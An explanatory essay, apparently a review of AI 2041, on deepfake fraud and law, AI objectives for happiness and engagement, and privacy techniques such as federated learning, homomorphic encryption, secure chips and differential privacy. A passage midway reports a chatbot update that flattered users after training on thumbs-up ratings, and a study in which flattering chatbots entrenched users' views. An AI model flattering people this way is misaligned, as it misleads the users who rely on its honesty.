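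Even if all this worked, it wouldn't eliminate deepfakes. A signature shows which device a picture came from and whether anybody has changed it since, but a camera will also sign a staged scene. Lee's rule that websites should demand proof for every photo would also harm some people. The human-rights campaigner Sam Gregory told Axios that such a system would in effect exclude people in the Global South, people with modified phones, and probably women and people in rural areas. A villager who films police violence on an old phone would look like a forger. And Amaka's blackmailer could send the clip to Amaka's family, who would be unlikely to ask for its signature.

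### A theft by video call

The best-known deepfake fraud took place over a video call, not on a public website. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and stopped doubting the request because they looked and sounded right.

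Everyone else on the call was fake. According to the Hong Kong police, the thieves had prepared the video in advance from publicly available footage. They had the employee introduce himself, gave him instructions and ended the meeting, with hardly any conversation. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million, to five bank accounts. The fraud was discovered only when he checked with head office. Arup said that nobody had broken into its computer systems.

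A scanner on a news site or social network would not have helped here, though a detector inside the meeting software might have detected the fakes. However good the fakes were, the fraud would probably have failed if the employee had called London on a number he already knew before the first transfer, or if a second person had needed to approve it through a separate channel. These checks are cheaper than a detector and don't depend on having more computing power than the forgers.

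Official statistics don't show how common such thefts are or how much deepfakes add to fraud losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. About $2.8 billion of this came from "business email compromise", in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. These figures cover only what victims reported and don't list deepfakes separately. Chandra and colleagues cite a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected in fraud between 2023 and 2024. The figure comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks, and it measures detected attempts rather than money lost.

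### Labelling and deepfake laws

Lee mentioned no laws when the ITU asked him what could be done about deepfakes. Governments have since passed many, and most of the labelling rules require marks on synthetic material, whereas his authentication scheme would mark real material.

China's rules are the most extensive. Since January 2023, providers of tools that edit faces or voices have had to tell users to get the consent of the person shown. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on synthetic content that could mislead people and a hidden record in the file. Platforms must look for this record and warn users about material that is, or may be, synthetic. This resembles Lee's universal scanner, but platforms mostly look for a label, which is far easier than judging the picture. The system is weak against criminals, who won't add the label. A year after the rules took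 effect, two Chinese researchers still described deepfakes as a major and growing source of risk. Their article, written for a state news agency's institute, is summarised in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter duty for art and satire. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

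The United States has no general labelling law, and free speech protections limit what it can ban. In 2019, California prohibited the malicious distribution of deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election unless the videos carried a disclosure, according to MIT's *What can we do as a society?* In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two later California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating the right to free speech. A law broad enough to ban fraudulent deepfakes of politicians can easily ban satirical ones too.

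Congress has gone furthest on sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist who worked on early versions, calls the result "a terrible law" in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. He objects that 48 hours is far too long on the internet, that the makers of apps that undress people in photos escape liability, and that the Act has no penalty for false complaints. The Act would not cover the clip of Amaka, which shows a kiss in a nightclub, because the Act applies only to nudity and sexual conduct.

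## An AI that optimises happiness, and the privacy of the data it needs

In the book's ninth story, *Isle of Happiness*, Chen gives an AI a kinder objective than selling advertisements or cutting premiums. Prince Mahdi, heir to the Qatari throne, is testing an "algorithm for happiness" on Al Saeida, a luxurious artificial island that the royal family has built. Mahdi expects the AI to succeed if it can collect enough information about everyone there, according to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of AI 2041*, a commercial digest. 3M's *AI Talk*, a review by the AI researcher V. Jagannathan, says the AI collects data from household devices and wearable sensors, camera footage, audio, health records and social media.

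Guests on Lee and Chen's island must agree to share all of this before they enter. One of them is Viktor, a once-famous Russian entrepreneur who came after a personal crisis. The AI works out his personality and tailors his days to it, and he enjoys himself until the pleasures wear off. Princess Akilah, Mahdi's sister, thinks the algorithm has the wrong aim. She wants a "eudaimonic" one, after the Greek word for living well, that would give the guests a community and a sense of purpose. She bases it on the work of Abraham Maslow, a psychologist who ranked human needs from food and safety up to fulfilling one's potential. In the end the guests rebel and Viktor escapes.

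### Happiness as an objective

Mahdi's algorithm may fail partly because it considers only immediate pleasure. Suppose a banquet gives Viktor 8 points of pleasure the first time and one point less each time after that, while a sailing lesson with the other guests gives him 2 points the first time and one point more each time after that. An AI that picks the higher-scoring activity each day will serve six banquets, then switch to sailing once the two scores are equal. Viktor will get 47 points over ten days, compared with 65 from ten sailing lessons.

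An AI that maximised the ten-day total would choose the sailing, but only if it could predict that Viktor would come to like it. It would need to know much more about him than whether he enjoyed his dinner, so the better objective makes the privacy problem worse. According to Shortform, Lee recognises that even Akilah's algorithm depends on private data, including health records and people's deepest wishes.

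Lee expects sensors to get better at detecting emotions, but he doesn't think they can capture everything that makes a person happy. He wants more research in neuroscience and psychology on how to measure and predict lasting satisfaction, and expects this to take a lot of experimentation.

Research on money and happiness shows how much the findings depend on the measure. Viktor cites findings that higher incomes stop bringing more happiness. Kahneman and Deaton found such a plateau in 2010, at about $75,000 a year, using mostly yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. Killingsworth found no plateau in 2021, when he had people rate their feelings on a sliding scale at random moments. In 2023 the two sides reanalysed the data together and concluded that the plateau existed only for roughly the least happy fifth of people. The yes-or-no questions could not distinguish happy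 people from very happy ones. An AI trained on the 2010 answers would have learned that it could do little more to make most rich guests happier.

Jagannathan objects that what makes people happy isn't a question for AI. He cites the ancient Indian sages, who taught that happiness depends on state of mind, not on possessions or surroundings. He is right that no amount of data can settle which definition of happiness to use. But an AI could do some good without a complete definition, for instance by noticing that a guest has stopped sleeping.

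### Paying for a better objective

Lee wants to fix the "misalignment of interest" between internet companies and their users by changing what the companies earn money from. In the *TIME* excerpt, he asks entrepreneurs and investors to find ways to tie profit to long-term benefits such as "increased wealth, knowledge, or happiness" instead of clicks and spending. A paid subscription is the obvious candidate, because customers who get nothing out of it can cancel.

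Milli and colleagues (2025) found good evidence of the misalignment on Twitter. In February 2023 they had about 800 users rate the tweets that the site's algorithm had chosen for them, along with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely people were to react to them. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer its political choices. They slightly preferred its choices overall, so the gap between what people click on and what they want affected only part of the feed.

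The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger but also removed more tweets from the other political side, which might strengthen echo chambers. Stated preferences are a better objective than clicks for Lee's purposes, but they don't account for the value of seeing opposing views.

A subscription doesn't necessarily change the objective either. Netflix sells subscriptions, yet in 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, named sleep as a competitor. People who watch a lot are less likely to cancel, so hours watched are a useful measure for Netflix. Since 2022 it has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements. Meta has offered Europeans an ad-free version of Facebook for a monthly fee since 2023, but paying the fee doesn't make the feed rank posts by how much good they do.

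Chatbots are a better test, because ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025 and OpenAI earned most of its revenue from subscriptions. That month OpenAI released an update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release had mostly liked it.

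The quick withdrawal supports Lee's view, since customers complained and the company had a reason to listen. But many users may not complain about subtler flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one. Those who used the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

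Subscriptions work best where customers can tell whether they have benefited. Customers can test Spanish lessons by trying to speak Spanish, but they may never know whether advice about a marriage helped, and will probably renew with the adviser who agrees with them.

### The law on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. That week, *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem* (Meyer, 2018) quoted an internet-law academic as saying that big data was "completely opposed to the basis of data protection". The law requires a company to have a specific purpose for personal data and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose, but machine learning often gets its value from collecting a lot of data and finding uses for it later.

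The GDPR would make the prince's scheme very hard to run, but Jagannathan is wrong to think it explicitly bans a system that collects everything about a person. "Happiness" is probably too vague to count as the specific purpose the law requires for collecting data. Guests would have to consent explicitly to the use of their health data, and could withdraw that consent at any time. Consent must also be freely given, and it probably isn't when guests who refuse can't enter the island.

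Consent to data sharing is also doubtful in Chen's *The Golden Elephant*. Whenever Nayana chooses "I need more time to consider", the insurer sends her new discounts. Her parents also have the right to share her data without asking her because she is a minor.

In an interview at the Davos forum, which his firm, Sinovation Ventures, republished in Chinese, Lee described American and European AI plans as timid about privacy and security and predicted that China's pragmatism would help it develop faster. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's *From Discovery to Implementation*, he said that every country would eventually have its own data laws. He said China's laws were strong against companies that sold or used data without consent but were not about individual privacy. That changed soon after the book came out, when China's Personal Information Protection Law, which Robbins mentioned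 in his review, took effect in November 2021. It lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and refuse decisions made by software alone.

In the Davos interview Lee also said that AI strengthens monopolies, because data leads to better products, which bring in money and more data. In his introductory note to *The Golden Elephant*, he warns of the risks of one company having so much data about its users. Al Saeida is an extreme case, since one royal family would hold every kind of data on every guest. Lee's technical answer is to let the AI learn from data that the AI's owner can't see.

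### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the same model to several hospitals. Each trains it on its own patients and sends back the adjusted numbers, known as weights, and the server averages them. The usual formula, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the weight from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same weight:

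w = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44

The server does this for every weight in the model, sends the results back, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

In his spoken summary Lee said this lets us "have our cake and eat it too", and he has a strong case in medicine. Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model at 20 hospitals and research centres around the world to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Its average AUC was 16% higher than that of models each institution trained alone. Pati and colleagues (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites to train a model that outlines a rare brain tumour. No single hospital sees enough patients with this tumour, and many hospitals couldn't legally have pooled their records.

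Hospitals never send patients' records to the server or to each other, but the weights a hospital returns depend on those records. If the hospital trained on only a few patients, someone who studies how the weights changed can sometimes reconstruct part of those patients' data.

Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding each hospital's contribution from the server. In the example, the hospitals' contributions before dividing by 1,000 are 20, 120 and 300. The small hospital and the middle one agree on a secret number, say 50, which the small one adds and the middle one subtracts. The middle and large hospitals do the same with 30. The server receives 70, 100 and 270, which reveal little about any one hospital but still add up to 440. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.44 as before.

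Adoption of federated learning has been uneven. Google uses it to improve word suggestions on its Android phone keyboard. Teo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 612 studies of its use in medicine and found that only about 5% involved real-life use. Hospitals record the same illness in different ways, and each hospital needs staff and computers to run the training.

### Homomorphic encryption and protected chips

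Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it can't read. A toy version, far too weak for real use, encrypts a number m as 3 to the power m, so 2 becomes 9 and 4 becomes 81. A server that doesn't know the code can multiply 9 by 81 and return 729. The owner of the data decodes 729 as 3 to the power 6, and so learns that 2 + 4 = 6. Real schemes add randomness, so that the same number encrypts differently each time, and allow multiplication as well as addition.

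The data stays hidden even from a dishonest server. As Fortune (2018) pointed out, a machine that stores the data without permission has only the encrypted version. But anyone with the key can read the result, and the encryption doesn't prove that the server did the right calculation.

Lee wrote in 2021 that computing on encrypted data "doesn't work on deep learning yet". That was fair for training, though Microsoft researchers had already run a small trained network on encrypted images of handwritten digits in 2016. The main obstacle is still speed. In 2024 Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics chip to put a single short text through BERT, a small language model from 2018. Intel demonstrated a specialised chip in early 2026 that does some encrypted calculations up to about 5,000 times faster than a server processor, so the speed gap between encrypted and ordinary computing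 may close well before 2041.

Homomorphic encryption is already practical for simpler tasks. Since 2024 Apple has used it to recognise landmarks in people's photos without seeing the photos. Encryption could not resolve some users' objection that Apple had switched the feature on by default without asking them first.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that decrypts incoming data, does the calculation and encrypts the result. The rest of the machine handles only encrypted data, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device can request a signed statement of which program the chip is running, a step called attestation.

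This is much faster. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests on one of Nvidia's chips. In 2025 WhatsApp began using TEEs to summarise people's unread messages on its servers without letting its owner, Meta, read them.

Lee overstated the protection when he wrote that a TEE "guarantees" that the decrypted data will never leave the chip. Researchers had already extracted secrets from Intel's version in 2018. In October 2025 another team did the same with newer Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. That attack required physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have, but the royal family of Al Saeida would have it.

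Lee wrote that each of the three techniques still had bottlenecks or technical problems that prevented developers from using it to build powerful AI while fully protecting personal data, but that he expected significant progress over the following twenty years.

### Differential privacy

All three techniques protect data during the calculation, but a finished model can also reveal things about the people in its training data. A language model, for example, may repeat a phone number it saw in training. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from D′. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

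P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including your data can raise the chance of any result from 10% to at most about 11%. With ε = 10, the formula allows a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly a promise at all. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has therefore told its customers very little.

Stronger protection needs more noise. If a hospital publishes its number of diabetes patients with ε = 0.1, the figure will typically be off by about 10. This hardly matters if the true number is 3,000, but it makes the figure useless if the true number is 12. For the same reason, models trained this way tend to lose the most accuracy for small groups.

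Differential privacy still greatly reduces the performance of large models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. By Google's comparison, it performed about as well as models trained without it five years earlier.

### What an insurer can do without seeing the data

In Chen's story, Ganesh Insurance already uses federated learning, Lee's favourite remedy. The company guarantees that it feeds data to its AI anonymously and that no third party can access the data. Nayana compares this guarantee to a farmer telling a turkey a week before Thanksgiving that it is safe. She suspects the promise is false, but everything that happens to her could still happen if Ganesh kept it.

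In the earlier pricing example, the insurer charged Northside 140 because that was the neighbourhood's average claim. With federated learning, Ganesh could calculate the same average from masked figures sent by customers' phones, without seeing anybody's claims. Differential privacy would add noise, but the price would barely change. If Northside has 10,000 customers, claims are capped at 1,000 and ε is 1, the noise would typically move the price by about 0.1.

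Dwork and Roth, in their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, discuss a similar case in which a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer and a smoker's insurance premium goes up. They do not count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. By that standard, Ganesh has not breached Sahej's privacy. If his family withdrew all its data, the model would still steer Nayana away from him, because it learned the pattern from millions of other people.

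The steering doesn't require Ganesh to see Nayana's data either. Her phone already holds her messages and browsing history, so the trained model can run there, detect that she is looking at Sahej's page and interrupt her without anyone at the company needing to know that Sahej exists. Lee expects AI to "know us better than we know ourselves" from every action, movement and word, all captured "in a secure way that protects our privacy". He may be right that both are possible at once, but privacy computing would then protect Nayana's data without preventing the AI from using it to steer her.

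None of this weakens Lee's case for medical AI. A patient with a brain tumour wants the surgeon to have the best possible outline of it, so the patient only has to worry about the hospital's model leaking data, which the techniques make less likely. Nayana has to worry about both a leak and the purpose of the model that uses her data.

Rules about how data is used would protect her more. European law already provides some of this protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as handling data on sexual orientation, because readers could infer the official's orientation from the name. By the same reasoning, shopping data that reveals a customer's ethnic origin might need the stronger protection that the GDPR gives to sensitive data, though it isn't clear that caste would count.

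Chang's *Superintelligent AI and the Right to Be Forgotten* goes further and proposes that the law regulate what an AI does instead of what data it holds. One of his proposals would restrict the conclusions a system may draw. Chang argues that a superintelligent AI could reconstruct anything its owners deleted, but the Ganesh story suggests that a much simpler AI would justify the same rule. The rule would be difficult to enforce, since a model can act on someone's caste without caste ever appearing in its output.

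Of Lee's techniques, the TEE could help most with this, because attestation shows which program will receive the data. Nayana's phone could send data only to programs that an independent inspector had approved. The inspector would still have to discover that a network trained to lower premiums also keeps teenagers of different castes apart, probably by testing it on made-up customers like Nayana and Sahej.
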